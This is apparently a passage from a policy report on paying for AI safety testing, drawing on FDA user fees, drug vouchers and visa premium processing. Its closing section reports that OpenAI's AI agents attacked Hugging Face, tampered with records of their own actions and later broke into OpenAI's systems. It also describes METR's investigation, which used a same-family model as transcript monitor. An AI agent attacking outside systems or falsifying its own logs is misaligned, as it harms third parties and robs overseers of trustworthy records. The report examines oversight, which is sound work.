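For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that needs clinical data and half as much for one that doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. It also pays a "program fee" of $416,857 a year for each prescription drug product it has on the market, up to five per approved application. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee on its first application.

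The company pays when it applies, so the FDA keeps the money whether it approves or rejects the drug. After a rejection, the company can resubmit the same product without paying a second fee. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the fee pays for reviewers and timely reviews but "does not buy yes" (*Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*).

The FDA's method of setting fees also weakens the link between its income and its approvals. The agency first sets its total fee revenue for the year, about $1.5 billion for 2027 before inflation and other adjustments, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. It then sets individual fees so that application fees bring in 20% of the total and program fees 80%, according to a 2025 Federal Register notice. Approving another drug therefore mostly divides the same total among more products. The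 application fee is an ordinary user fee, but the program fee is closer to a levy because companies owe it even in years when they have nothing under review.

The FDA now depends heavily on these fees. The Yale researchers found that in fiscal year 2024, fees covered 69% of its budget for small-molecule drugs (which include most pills) and 53% of its budget for biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms). In 2008, fees covered about half of spending on new drug reviews. The measures differ, but they suggest the share has grown.

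### What the FDA promises

The FDA's main goal is to act on 90% of applications within 10 months for a standard review and 6 months for a priority review. Priority reviews are mostly for drugs that could improve treatment substantially, although some companies get one with a voucher. For new molecules and biologics, the period starts after the FDA has taken 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review, so the goals are about 12 and 8 months from submission.

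FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives these results for original applications filed the year before:

| Application | Goal | Decided on time |
|---|---|---|
| New molecule or biologic, priority | 6 months after the 60-day check | 38 of 40 |
| New molecule or biologic, standard | 10 months after the 60-day check | 27 of 29 |
| Other new drug, priority | 6 months after receipt | 9 of 9 |
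| Other new drug, standard | 10 months after receipt | 46 of 47 |

If the FDA misses a review goal, the application stays pending, and the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. This default hold is the opposite of the default release in OpenAI's plan for CAISI. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* reports a run of late decisions after more than a decade of very high on-time rates.

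The FDA can also meet a goal by turning down an application on time, with a "complete response" letter that lists what is wrong with it. According to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review. At least some of the others will be approved later, after the company fixes the problems and the FDA completes a second review within two or six months.

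A reviewer who runs short of time can send a complete response letter instead of approving a doubtful drug, but this option can also lead to needless rejections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) argues that the FDA sends too many of these letters for drugs it eventually approves, often because of problems at a factory even though the clinical evidence is strong.

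### The floor under public funding

Without a safeguard, Congress could cut the FDA's appropriation by a dollar for every dollar that companies paid in fees, and the companies would be paying millions for reviews no faster than before. Congress needed their support for the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, so it included a safeguard, which American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* describes as a statutory "trigger" that ensures fees supplement public funding.

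Under the current version, the FDA has to refund the fees if Congress appropriates less for the agency's salaries and expenses than it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. A second test requires the agency to keep spending a similar inflation-adjusted amount of public money on drug review.

A budget committee that cut slightly below the floor to save a few million dollars could therefore cost the FDA more than a billion dollars in fees. The FDA's fee income also depends on Congress passing a budget each year, because the annual program fees are due only once an appropriations act provides for their collection.

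But the floor does not make public funding grow with the workload. Suppose drug review starts with $100 million from Congress and $100 million from fees. If costs then double after inflation and fees cover the whole increase, Congress still meets the floor with its $100 million, while the fee-funded share rises from 50% to 75%. A floor set as a share of total spending would have prevented that, but it would also have required Congress to appropriate more whenever companies agreed to pay more.

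### Faster reviews, and how much the Act explains

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, drug approval took an average of more than 29 months in 1992, while the median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber also says that 70% of new medicines used to reach patients abroad first, whereas about 70% now get their first approval in the United States.

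The improvement is real, but the comparison probably exaggerates it, because a few very long reviews raise an average much more than a median. The Act also brought in money, staff and deadlines together, so comparing the years before and after it can't show how much each contributed. More reviewers would have shortened the waits even without deadlines, as the second team did in the worked example.

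Today's median review times also match the goals almost exactly. In 2008, Douglas Throckmorton, then a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, similarly told an industry conference that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Reviewers seem to use nearly all the time they have, and some may need more.

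### Safety problems in drugs approved near the deadline

Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University, with Zucker and Avorn, tested whether this last-minute rush does harm. Their 2008 article, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, covered drugs the FDA approved from 1993 to 2005. It compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times, counting how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

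The first published figures were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the rest. The FDA said its approval dates differed from Carpenter's and it could not reproduce the result. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the agency, rejected the idea that deadlines affect safety and said the FDA "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

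Carpenter published a correction just over three months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the new rates were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for the 226 others. He admitted his team had missed four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records were missing "a whole bunch". He also released his raw data and a 151-page memo.

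The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to about three, which is still large. But the rates reflect only about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so the result depends heavily on the disputed approval dates. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% and 6%, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

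Throckmorton's remark suggests a large disagreement over dates or definitions. Carpenter's team counted 88 of 314 drugs, or 28%, as approved near the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with a "vast majority".

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with a longer sample that included drugs from before 1992, when the FDA had no deadlines. This let them check whether the deadlines caused decisions to bunch up. They found that decisions did bunch up just before the deadline and that these approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

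One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more likely to cause problems later, whatever the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching drugs with similar characteristics, but matching can't remove differences that the data don't record.

Data on the FDA's advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, indicated that deadlines may cause harm by cutting short the last stage of a review, when staff settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing known risks. A drug that deserves approval might still harm people if its label doesn't warn doctors which patients are at risk.

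FDA staff again disputed the result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, said that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious explanations other than the deadline. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

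The dispute is unresolved. The FDA's economists had access to its records but were defending their own agency. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out an effect, especially when serious safety problems are so few. There is strong evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, but only suggestive evidence that they make its approvals less safe. Citing only the 2008 figures overstates the evidence for an effect on safety.

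Such an effect would be unsurprising, though, given the incentives. Everyone can see when a decision is late, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that the agency may lose money as a result. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and often years away. Officials who want to protect their budget therefore have more reason to hurry than to do another check.

### Whether faster review saved more than it cost

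Judging drug review requires counting both the rate at which bad drugs are approved and the harm to patients when good drugs arrive late. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, adds that strict and costly review leads companies to develop fewer drugs.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the economic value of earlier access to drugs under the Act's first two five-year terms was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also calculated an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs submitted in those years that later left the market for safety reasons. The lowest estimate of the gain was two and a half times this upper bound.

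That is a strong argument against returning to 29-month reviews. However, the bound covers only withdrawn drugs. It omits drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, which are the larger concern if deadlines mainly make labelling worse. Even so, the omitted harm would have to be very large to reverse the result.

Philipson and Carpenter can both be right, because the Act as a whole may have saved many lives while its deadlines caused some avoidable harm. On the corrected 2008 figures, about nine more of the drugs approved near their deadlines had serious problems than would have at the other drugs' rate. Carpenter and colleagues concede that deadlines may still bring a net benefit.

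In the 2008 article, quoted in Psychiatric Times, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued that the FDA could keep the speed and avoid the harm by relying more on staff and less on deadlines. The worked example supports relying more on staff, but it is less clear that companies would have agreed to pay for the staff without a promise about review times.

### Who negotiates the goals

The detailed goals are in a "commitment letter" that the FDA negotiates with industry every five years. The 1992 Act required agency and industry representatives to agree on the goals that the fees would support. Congress then receives the goals in a document separate from the bill (Congressional Record, 2022). Legislators have little room to object by that stage. The law firm Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) explains that Congress treats the bill as "must pass" because the FDA would lose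 critical funding without it.

Critics fear that this gives drug companies too much influence over their regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) says that views of the Act are generally favourable, but that the same disputes return at each renewal over the balance between fees and appropriations, conflicts of interest, and the tension between speed and safety. At the start of the current round, the consumer group Public Citizen called for a different negotiating process in its *Comments to the FDA about the Eighth Reauthorization*.

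The public has a separate, weaker role in the talks. The law calls for monthly meetings with patient and consumer groups, but the Yale researchers counted only six during more than a year of negotiations for the 2022 renewal. The current round had held seven by May 2026. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that the sixth, in April, presented an agreement that officials had already drafted with industry. Some participants asked for independent researchers to have access to data. The seventh lasted half an hour and confirmed that negotiations were over, according to FDA minutes.

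The Yale researchers want public representatives to join the FDA's negotiations with industry instead of meeting the agency separately. They also want the agency to publish its responses to comments on the draft letter. They accept that openness could slow the talks but point out that closed negotiations have also run late. For the drugs themselves, they propose more scrutiny of accelerated approvals, more weight on outcomes that patients notice, and stricter enforcement of the studies companies are required to do after approval.

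Follow-up studies of approved drugs are the clearest example of what the negotiations leave out. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures says in its 2026 paper, *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) User Fee Priorities*, that the FDA required such studies for over two-thirds of the new drugs it approved between 2016 and 2024, and that companies finished only a third of the studies on time. Over 60% of the drugs with completed studies then needed label changes. Arnold Ventures wants Congress to set targets for completing these studies, like those for review speed.

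None of this proves that companies buy approvals, and the FDA's first-round rejections are evidence against it. Industry's influence comes earlier, when the agency negotiates what it will measure and promise. Companies lose sales every week a review is late, so they have good reason to bargain hard over review times. A late follow-up study mostly harms patients, who don't take part in the negotiations. Fees can also pay for safety work after approval, and BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), from the biotechnology industry's trade association, says that they fund safety specialists as well as reviewers. But someone has to ask for this work in the negotiations.

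### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's power to collect these fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency published a draft agreement for the next five years in August 2026 and took comments until 16 October. It must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

The draft agreement leaves the main review goals unchanged. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the draft would halve the application fee for companies that run an early clinical trial in the United States, which reflects the Trump administration's wish to bring drug development back to the country. An outside assessor would study first-round reviews to find out why the FDA rejects applications, misses goals or extends its deadlines. The main industry associations support the agreement.

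The draft also allows one extension of the goal date when a company responds to problems inspectors find at its factory, as Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains. This is a narrow version of the limited extension Khan proposed for AI tests, and it depends on a specific event rather than a general claim of overwork.

Another clause would reserve fee money for hiring and keeping drug reviewers. The FDA needs it because its drug centre lost about 18% of its workforce in fiscal year 2025 and its biologics centre lost 16%, according to an opinion piece in BioSpace. The fees companies had paid for reviewers didn't prevent these losses, since the administration still cut jobs and restricted hiring.

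The FDA's on-time results show little effect from the cuts. The agency met all ten review goals for fiscal year 2024 submissions and was on course to meet eight of ten for 2025, with each shortfall due to one late decision in a small category. Perhaps the agency had spare capacity or moved people from work without a deadline. Reviewers may also have looked less closely, which on-time results don't measure.

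Renewal is likely but could be difficult. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has spoken out against user fees, and Marty Makary, who has since left his post as FDA commissioner, said in 2025 that he wanted to lower them. Lower fees would mean fewer reviewers unless Congress appropriated more money. Despite their criticism, the Yale researchers consider the fees essential while the administration is also proposing to cut public funding.

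### Why AI testing is a harder case

A drug company spends years on clinical trials before the FDA's deadline starts to run, and the reviewers then check the submitted evidence against settled standards for safety and effectiveness. AI evaluators mostly have to produce the evidence themselves, with methods they are still inventing. If they are rushed, they may skip tests and leave no results for anyone to check later, whereas a trial that a rushed drug reviewer misreads can be read again by someone else.

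Settled standards also make it easier to decide when a review can start. The FDA can refuse an incomplete application because it knows what a complete one contains. An AI evaluator may discover halfway through that it needs another version of the model or a different test. The evaluator would find it difficult to promise a fixed time for work of unknown length, and doing so might discourage it from following up a surprising result.

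Reviewers' mistakes are also harder to count for AI models than for drugs. Carpenter could look for withdrawals and boxed warnings among more than 300 drugs. Far fewer frontier models come out, developers replace them within months, and no public register links harm from a model to a danger that its testers missed. Researchers might therefore be unable to tell if deadlines made AI testing worse.

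The fees would be affordable. Charging the FDA's full application fee for each of the 21 models a year in the worked example would raise about $97 million, close to the $100 million that Obernolte proposed for CAISI. Congress would need to set a minimum appropriation; otherwise, the fees could replace the $10 million that CAISI gets now.

Negotiating goals with AI developers would be riskier than negotiating them with drug companies. Only about five large developers would pay fees, and they know more about the tests than the government does. They would probably ask for quick reports. Goals that covered only speed would reward the evaluator for dropping slow agentic tests, so the agreement would also have to specify how many risks to cover, how often to repeat each test, and how much time to leave for retesting after a fix.

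## Paying for a faster decision: drug vouchers and visa premium processing

A company that wants a faster decision on an ordinary drug can buy a voucher from another company, since the review fees that every drug company pays don't move its application ahead of others. An employer hiring a foreign worker can pay the US immigration agency directly for a faster decision. Both arrangements have existed long enough to give some evidence of how paid priority affects reviewers and the applicants who don't pay.

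### How a company gets and uses a voucher

Few companies develop treatments for diseases such as leishmaniasis or sleeping sickness, because most of the patients are poor. *Developing Drugs For Developing Countries* (Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, 2006) proposed a reward that would cost taxpayers little. A company that won approval for such a treatment would receive a voucher for faster FDA review of a different drug. It could use the voucher on a likely bestseller of its own or sell the voucher to a company that had one.

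They estimated what a buyer would pay from the value of selling a successful drug a year sooner. They assumed that priority would cut the review from 18.4 months to 6.4, and that an average drug in the top tenth by value was worth $2.92 billion to its maker. At a discount rate of 11% a year, the voucher was worth $322 million. They estimated that the faster review would cost the FDA only $1 million extra, which the voucher's user would pay as an additional fee. They argued that, with this money, the FDA should not need to slow its reviews of other drugs.

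Congress created vouchers for drugs that treat tropical diseases in 2007, rare childhood diseases in 2012, and harm from threats such as anthrax and nerve agents in 2016. *Drug Development* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how they work. A company requests a voucher when it applies for approval of an eligible drug, and receives it if the FDA approves the drug. Companies can resell a voucher any number of times. The company that uses it gives the FDA 90 days' notice and pays an extra fee. The FDA then aims to finish its review in 6 months instead of 10, though the voucher doesn't guarantee approval.

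By September 2019 the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers, and companies had sold at least 17 of them. Known prices ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million, but those from February 2017 to September 2019 were all between $80 million and $130 million. In May 2025 the biotechnology company Abeona Therapeutics announced that it had sold one for $155 million.

These prices are close to what the 2006 calculation would predict. Priority review now saves about four months instead of twelve, which would reduce the 2006 estimate of $322 million to a third, or about $107 million, before adjusting for inflation. Buyers also have reasons besides earning income sooner. Three of the seven companies GAO consulted said they might use a voucher to reach the market before a competitor.

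The FDA receives little of this money. The extra fee was about $2.5 million in fiscal year 2025, according to a page that Ridley maintains at Duke University. At late-2010s prices, at least 97% of what a buyer spent on speed went to the company that sold the voucher. The FDA therefore has no reason to slow ordinary reviews to raise the price of priority, but it also gets little money for hiring.

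The vouchers remain popular in Congress. The childhood-disease programme had lapsed, but President Trump signed a law on 3 February 2026 that revived it until September 2029. Since 2012, the FDA has awarded 63 of these vouchers covering 47 diseases, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). The law firm Akin notes that the new law also orders another GAO study of whether the programme works.

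It is still in doubt whether vouchers lead to more drug development. The few studies that GAO found in 2020 showed little or no effect. All seven companies that spoke to GAO said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but only one called them pivotal. There is at least one good example of a voucher helping: moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that had been sitting unused at a drug manufacturer. The head of the nonprofit that completed its development told Ridley that the voucher's value attracted the necessary funding.

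### The work that vouchers displace

FDA officials have disliked the programme from the start. GAO's *Rare Diseases* (2016) reports that they opposed renewing the childhood-disease vouchers, which they said strained the agency's resources and interfered with its ability to set public health priorities. A voucher gives priority review to a drug that wouldn't qualify on its merits, and the first company to redeem a childhood-disease voucher used it for a cholesterol drug for adults.

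An unnamed FDA source told the news site STAT that well-meaning academics, advocates and legislators had "'sold' FDA to the highest bidder", according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Drug program for rare pediatric diseases gets reprieve, but does it work?*.

Vouchers accounted for less than 1% of the FDA's reviews in any year from 2011 to 2018, but the extra work falls unevenly across the agency. Reviewing a diabetes drug takes diabetes specialists, and the FDA says it can't move reviewers between divisions for each voucher, according to RAPS. It also can't predict which division will need help, so it can't hire in advance. Vouchers never expire, and companies were still holding 15 of the first 31 in September 2019. Ninety days' notice is too short to recruit and train a specialist.

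The extra fee was supposed to solve this problem. By 2019 the FDA had collected almost $44 million from 16 vouchers, or about $2.75 million each. That is more than the $1 million Ridley and colleagues thought a priority review would add to the agency's costs. But the FDA doesn't track what vouchers cost it, so it can't tell whether the fees are enough. It is equally hard to tell whether other companies had to wait, or for how long.

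Ridley's page now acknowledges that speeding up one drug could slow others. It suggests that the FDA plan for an average number of vouchers. If companies used four every year, the agency could count on $10 million for permanent staff. That would help the FDA handle the total workload, but it would still have to guess which specialists to hire.

### Drug decisions in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster scheme, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Its target is a decision within one to two months, and companies can't sell the voucher. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five national priorities, including unmet medical needs, manufacturing in the United States and affordability, and a product has to serve one of them to qualify. A company can therefore get a faster decision by building a factory in the United States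 or cutting a product's price, instead of paying a fee.

The promised review time does not cover all of the FDA's work. According to the FDA's launch announcement, a company must submit its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the final application, so reviewers can start early. The FDA can also extend the review if the data are incomplete, the main trial results are ambiguous or the case is particularly complex.

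The scheme sped up decisions. The FDA approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after filing, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces Public Hearing And Opportunity To Comment On National Priority Voucher* (2026). According to a Reuters investigation summarised in McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026), 22 drugs had received vouchers by November 2026 and 12 of them had won approval, several at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. The approved products include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy.

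Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025, thinks two months is too short for a thorough review. He told an industry meeting that developing a drug takes 7 to 12 years, so a review of some months is reasonable. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reports that he also objected to a commissioner pressing reviewers to hurry, and to senior officials deciding on drugs without necessarily knowing much about drug review. Few people know the work better than Stein, though losing his job in the administration's layoffs may affect his view.

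The consumer group CSPI (2026) warned that the short timeline could pull staff away from drugs that matter more for public health, particularly if officials award vouchers for political reasons. That concern is plausible, since the scheme drew scrutiny over possible favours to companies that had met Trump's demands, for instance by lowering prices. The FDA had planned to choose at most five products but chose more than four times as many.

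None of this proves that the FDA approved an unsafe drug. The first approval came in December 2025, so there has been little time for rare side effects to emerge. Speed may still make an approval less useful, since Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s Plan to Speed Drug Reviews Risks Skepticism From Insurers* (2025) reports that insurers have been sceptical of fast evaluations and may be reluctant to pay for the drugs.

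The scheme has faded since Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched it, left in May 2026. Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved it, that no company had received a voucher since his departure, and that career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still under review. An FDA spokesperson disputed this in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, saying that work under the pilot was continuing. Either way, companies that planned a launch around a two-month review can no longer count on getting one.

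### Premium processing for visas

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) has sold faster decisions since 2001. An employer petitioning for a foreign worker can pay a little under $3,000 on top of the ordinary fees. The agency then promises to act within 15 business days for most types of work visa, or 45 for some green card categories. If it misses the deadline, it refunds the extra fee and continues to expedite the case.

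The agency can meet its deadline by asking for more evidence instead of deciding the petition, and a new period starts when the reply arrives. An officer who is running out of time therefore doesn't have to choose between a careless approval and a refund, but employers may have to answer questions that a less hurried officer wouldn't have asked.

The premium fee goes to USCIS, which gets nearly all its income from fees. Congress originally reserved the money for the premium service and for improving the agency's systems. In 2020, with USCIS short of money, Congress raised the main premium fee from $1,440 to $2,500 and let the agency spend the revenue on reducing backlogs and on other casework. Applicants who don't pay the premium fee can now benefit from it too, as long as the agency uses the money to hire more officers.

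In 2017, however, USCIS concluded that premium processing was making its backlog worse. In March it announced that it would suspend the service for up to six months from 3 April for H-1B petitions, which cover workers in jobs that normally require a degree. The agency said heavy demand and a surge in premium requests had kept it from processing older petitions. Some of these were extensions approaching 240 days, after which many workers have to stop working if they still have no decision. During the suspension, employers could request a faster decision at no charge if they met certain criteria, such as an emergency or severe financial loss.

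USCIS restored the service in stages by October, then suspended it for many H-1B petitions again in 2018. The agency's explanation is plausible, because officers who have 15 days to act on one group of petitions will leave the others until later, and the agency can't immediately turn fees into trained officers. But the explanation isn't independent evidence, and the Trump administration had other reasons to make H-1B visas less convenient.

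### When a fast track does harm

The three schemes sell or award speed in different ways, and the complaints about them differ too.

| | Tradable drug voucher | National priority voucher | Premium processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 6 months instead of 10 | 1 to 2 months instead of 10 to 12 | 15 business days for most work visas |
| Who gets priority | Any company that earns or buys a voucher | Companies the FDA selects | Any eligible applicant who pays |
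| Where the price goes | Mostly to the company selling the voucher | No sale, but the product must serve a national priority | To the agency |
| Main complaint | Staff work on drugs that aren't health priorities | Too little time and possible favouritism | Older petitions wait longer |

Other applicants suffer most when many people pay for priority and the same staff handle both lines. This follows from the arithmetic of priority lines and fits the agency's account of 2017. A small fast track can also cause trouble if the work falls on a few specialists. Before selling priority, an agency should check the spare capacity of its busiest team as well as the average across all teams.

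Extra money prevents this harm only if the agency gets it early enough to have staff in place before the urgent cases come in. An annual charge can do that, but a fee paid with each application mostly can't. Premium revenue can still pay for officers who will handle later cases, though if demand falls, the agency has to pay their salaries from other funds.

The quality of review depends more on how much time the fast track allows than on whether anyone pays for it. The FDA routinely reviews important drugs in six months, and a voucher adds a less important drug to those reviews. Ridley and colleagues argued that faster reviews had not led to more withdrawals. Companies withdrew about 2.7% of drugs from 1971 to 1993 and 2.3% from 1994 to 2004, when reviews were much shorter. They also cited research by Mary Olson that linked faster reviews to more adverse reactions, although they considered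 her data limited. This evidence doesn't cover two-month reviews.

Reviewers also need a safe way to respond when time runs out. A drug reviewer can reject an application and a visa officer can ask for more evidence, and either way the applicant keeps waiting. An AI evaluator has no such option if the developer can release its model anyway.

### What a paid fast track for AI testing might look like

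No testing body is known to sell faster AI safety testing, and the main 2026 proposals for mandatory testing don't include paid priority. A private assessor could charge a developer extra for a rush job without publishing its terms, so there may be examples that outsiders don't know about.

In a simple public version, a government institute would normally test models in order of arrival, but a developer could pay to have its test start sooner. The fee would help hire more testers.

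Developers would pay for priority only if they needed the test. Where testing is voluntary, a company in a hurry can release its model without waiting. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer can release its model once the deadline passes, so a developer that expects a bad result would prefer the slower review. Paid priority makes most sense under default hold, where a developer loses sales every week its model waits.

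The best argument for a fast track is that some tests are urgent. A developer may need an outsider to check a fix after discovering that people can bypass the safeguards on a model already on sale. Users and the public remain exposed until the fix works. If the check is short, moving it forward would delay other models only a little.

Another argument is that the fees would pay for testers whom Congress has not funded. Companies have paid $80 million or more to get a decision on a drug four months sooner, so an AI developer facing a mandatory hold might well pay a few million dollars to save several weeks. Four sales a year at $5 million each would cover the $20 million assumed for a second team in the worked example, and that team would shorten the wait for all developers, including those that did not pay.

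But urgency is a better reason to have a fast track than to charge for it. The developer with the most to gain from an early test may just have the most commercially valuable product, as happened with the cholesterol drug. USCIS offered a free alternative in 2017, when it stopped selling premium processing but kept considering emergency requests. An AI tester could likewise move a model up the queue at no charge if it met published criteria for when the public needs a result quickly. Repairs to models already in use would be an obvious category.

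Charging would also favour the richest developers. A few million dollars means little to OpenAI or Google but a lot to a newcomer. Setting the fee in proportion to revenue would reduce that advantage. Large companies could still pay to get ahead of each other, though they would gain nothing if they all did so.

If a tester promised a fast result and had to refund the fee whenever it finished late, it would lose money just when it found something that needed more investigation. A tester should therefore sell an earlier start without promising an earlier finish. Developers would pay less for that because they still couldn't be sure of their release date, but a paid test could be as thorough as any other.

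Dependence on the revenue is harder to avoid. In 2017 USCIS could suspend premium processing for one visa category because it had many other customers. A tester with about five large customers might have to lay off staff if two of them stopped paying. It would also have little reason to shorten the ordinary line, because the long wait makes priority worth buying. As at the FDA, the money might not match the work. A priority fee for a model with alarming cyber skills doesn't help much if the tester is short of virologists.

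The government could stop the tester's salaries from depending on sales of priority by sending the fees to the Treasury and giving the tester a fixed budget. Another option, modelled on drug vouchers, is to award priority instead of selling it. A developer might earn an earlier start by giving evaluators a version without safeguards well before launch, or by leaving more time for retesting. The tester would then receive something it needs that only a developer can provide. The rules for earning priority would have to be fixed in advance, because the FDA's 2025 scheme shows how quickly people suspect favouritism when officials choose the winners. That suspicion would be hard to dispel in Washington, where the administration has already feuded with one of the main developers.

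Giving urgent public risks priority for free and charging every large developer the same fee to pay for staff would deliver most of the benefits of a paid fast track. Selling priority as well would mainly bring in extra revenue.

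## Evaluators who depend on the developers they test

Developers decide whether private evaluators can see an unreleased AI model at all, and sometimes they also pay the evaluators. These evaluators can't keep developers waiting the way a government agency can with the drug companies and visa applicants that pay it. CNBC (2026) describes these evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, whose support Anthropic and OpenAI sought in autumn 2026 as criticism of the two companies grew.

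### Donations, contracts and free computing

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments. It does accept free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for model use, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

METR gets most of its money from donations. It lists foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts among its supporters, along with Britain's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office. It turns down donations from employees of frontier developers.

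In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The $71 million equals seven years of CAISI's appropriation, though donors may spread it over several years. METR needs large sums partly for salaries. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete with developers on pay because it recruits people who might otherwise work for them.

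CNBC names Apollo Research and Transluce alongside METR as groups the developers have turned to. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, a nonprofit, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's AEF-1 standard includes questions about conflicts of interest, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, according to NPR.

Commercial testers need customers. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Its investors will expect revenue, and AI developers are among its richest potential customers. Large consulting and auditing firms have also entered the field, and Anthropic now pays one of them, Accenture, to evaluate it.

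### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI paid no fee but gave the team free credits for its models, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

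That is roughly $67,000 a day, but less than 1% of what donors had promised METR. METR could have removed the most obvious objection by buying the credits itself, but it also needed things it could not buy. OpenAI's cyber filters at first interfered with the analysis, and only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI also raised METR's rate limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and decided which records METR could see.

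The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were too long for people to read. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that this model came from the same family as the agents under investigation. Sol had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set. It found 96 instances of agents tampering with records of their own actions but missed several others, which METR attributes mainly to the complexity of the tampering. A rival's model would have been more independent, but using one would have required METR to send OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

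METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled a list METR had published earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out related behaviour in training since May and a later break-in to its own systems. The agreement excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The report is therefore much more useful for learning what happened than for judging whether it could happen again.

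Within these limits, OpenAI shared more data as the work went on. It first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. By the third visit, OpenAI had added the set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR thinks the extra data greatly strengthened the report.

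The only publication right METR secured at the outset was to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the top of the public report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. This is an improvement on METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude, when confidentiality agreements left it with no right to publish, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of what was removed.

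METR discloses in a footnote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but its dependence on these relationships means a developer can influence a report without paying for it, and perhaps without asking for anything.

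A commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies wouldn't grant that voluntarily, the commenter suggested, the law should require it after serious incidents.

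### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both made their promises to embed outside evaluators on 12 September.

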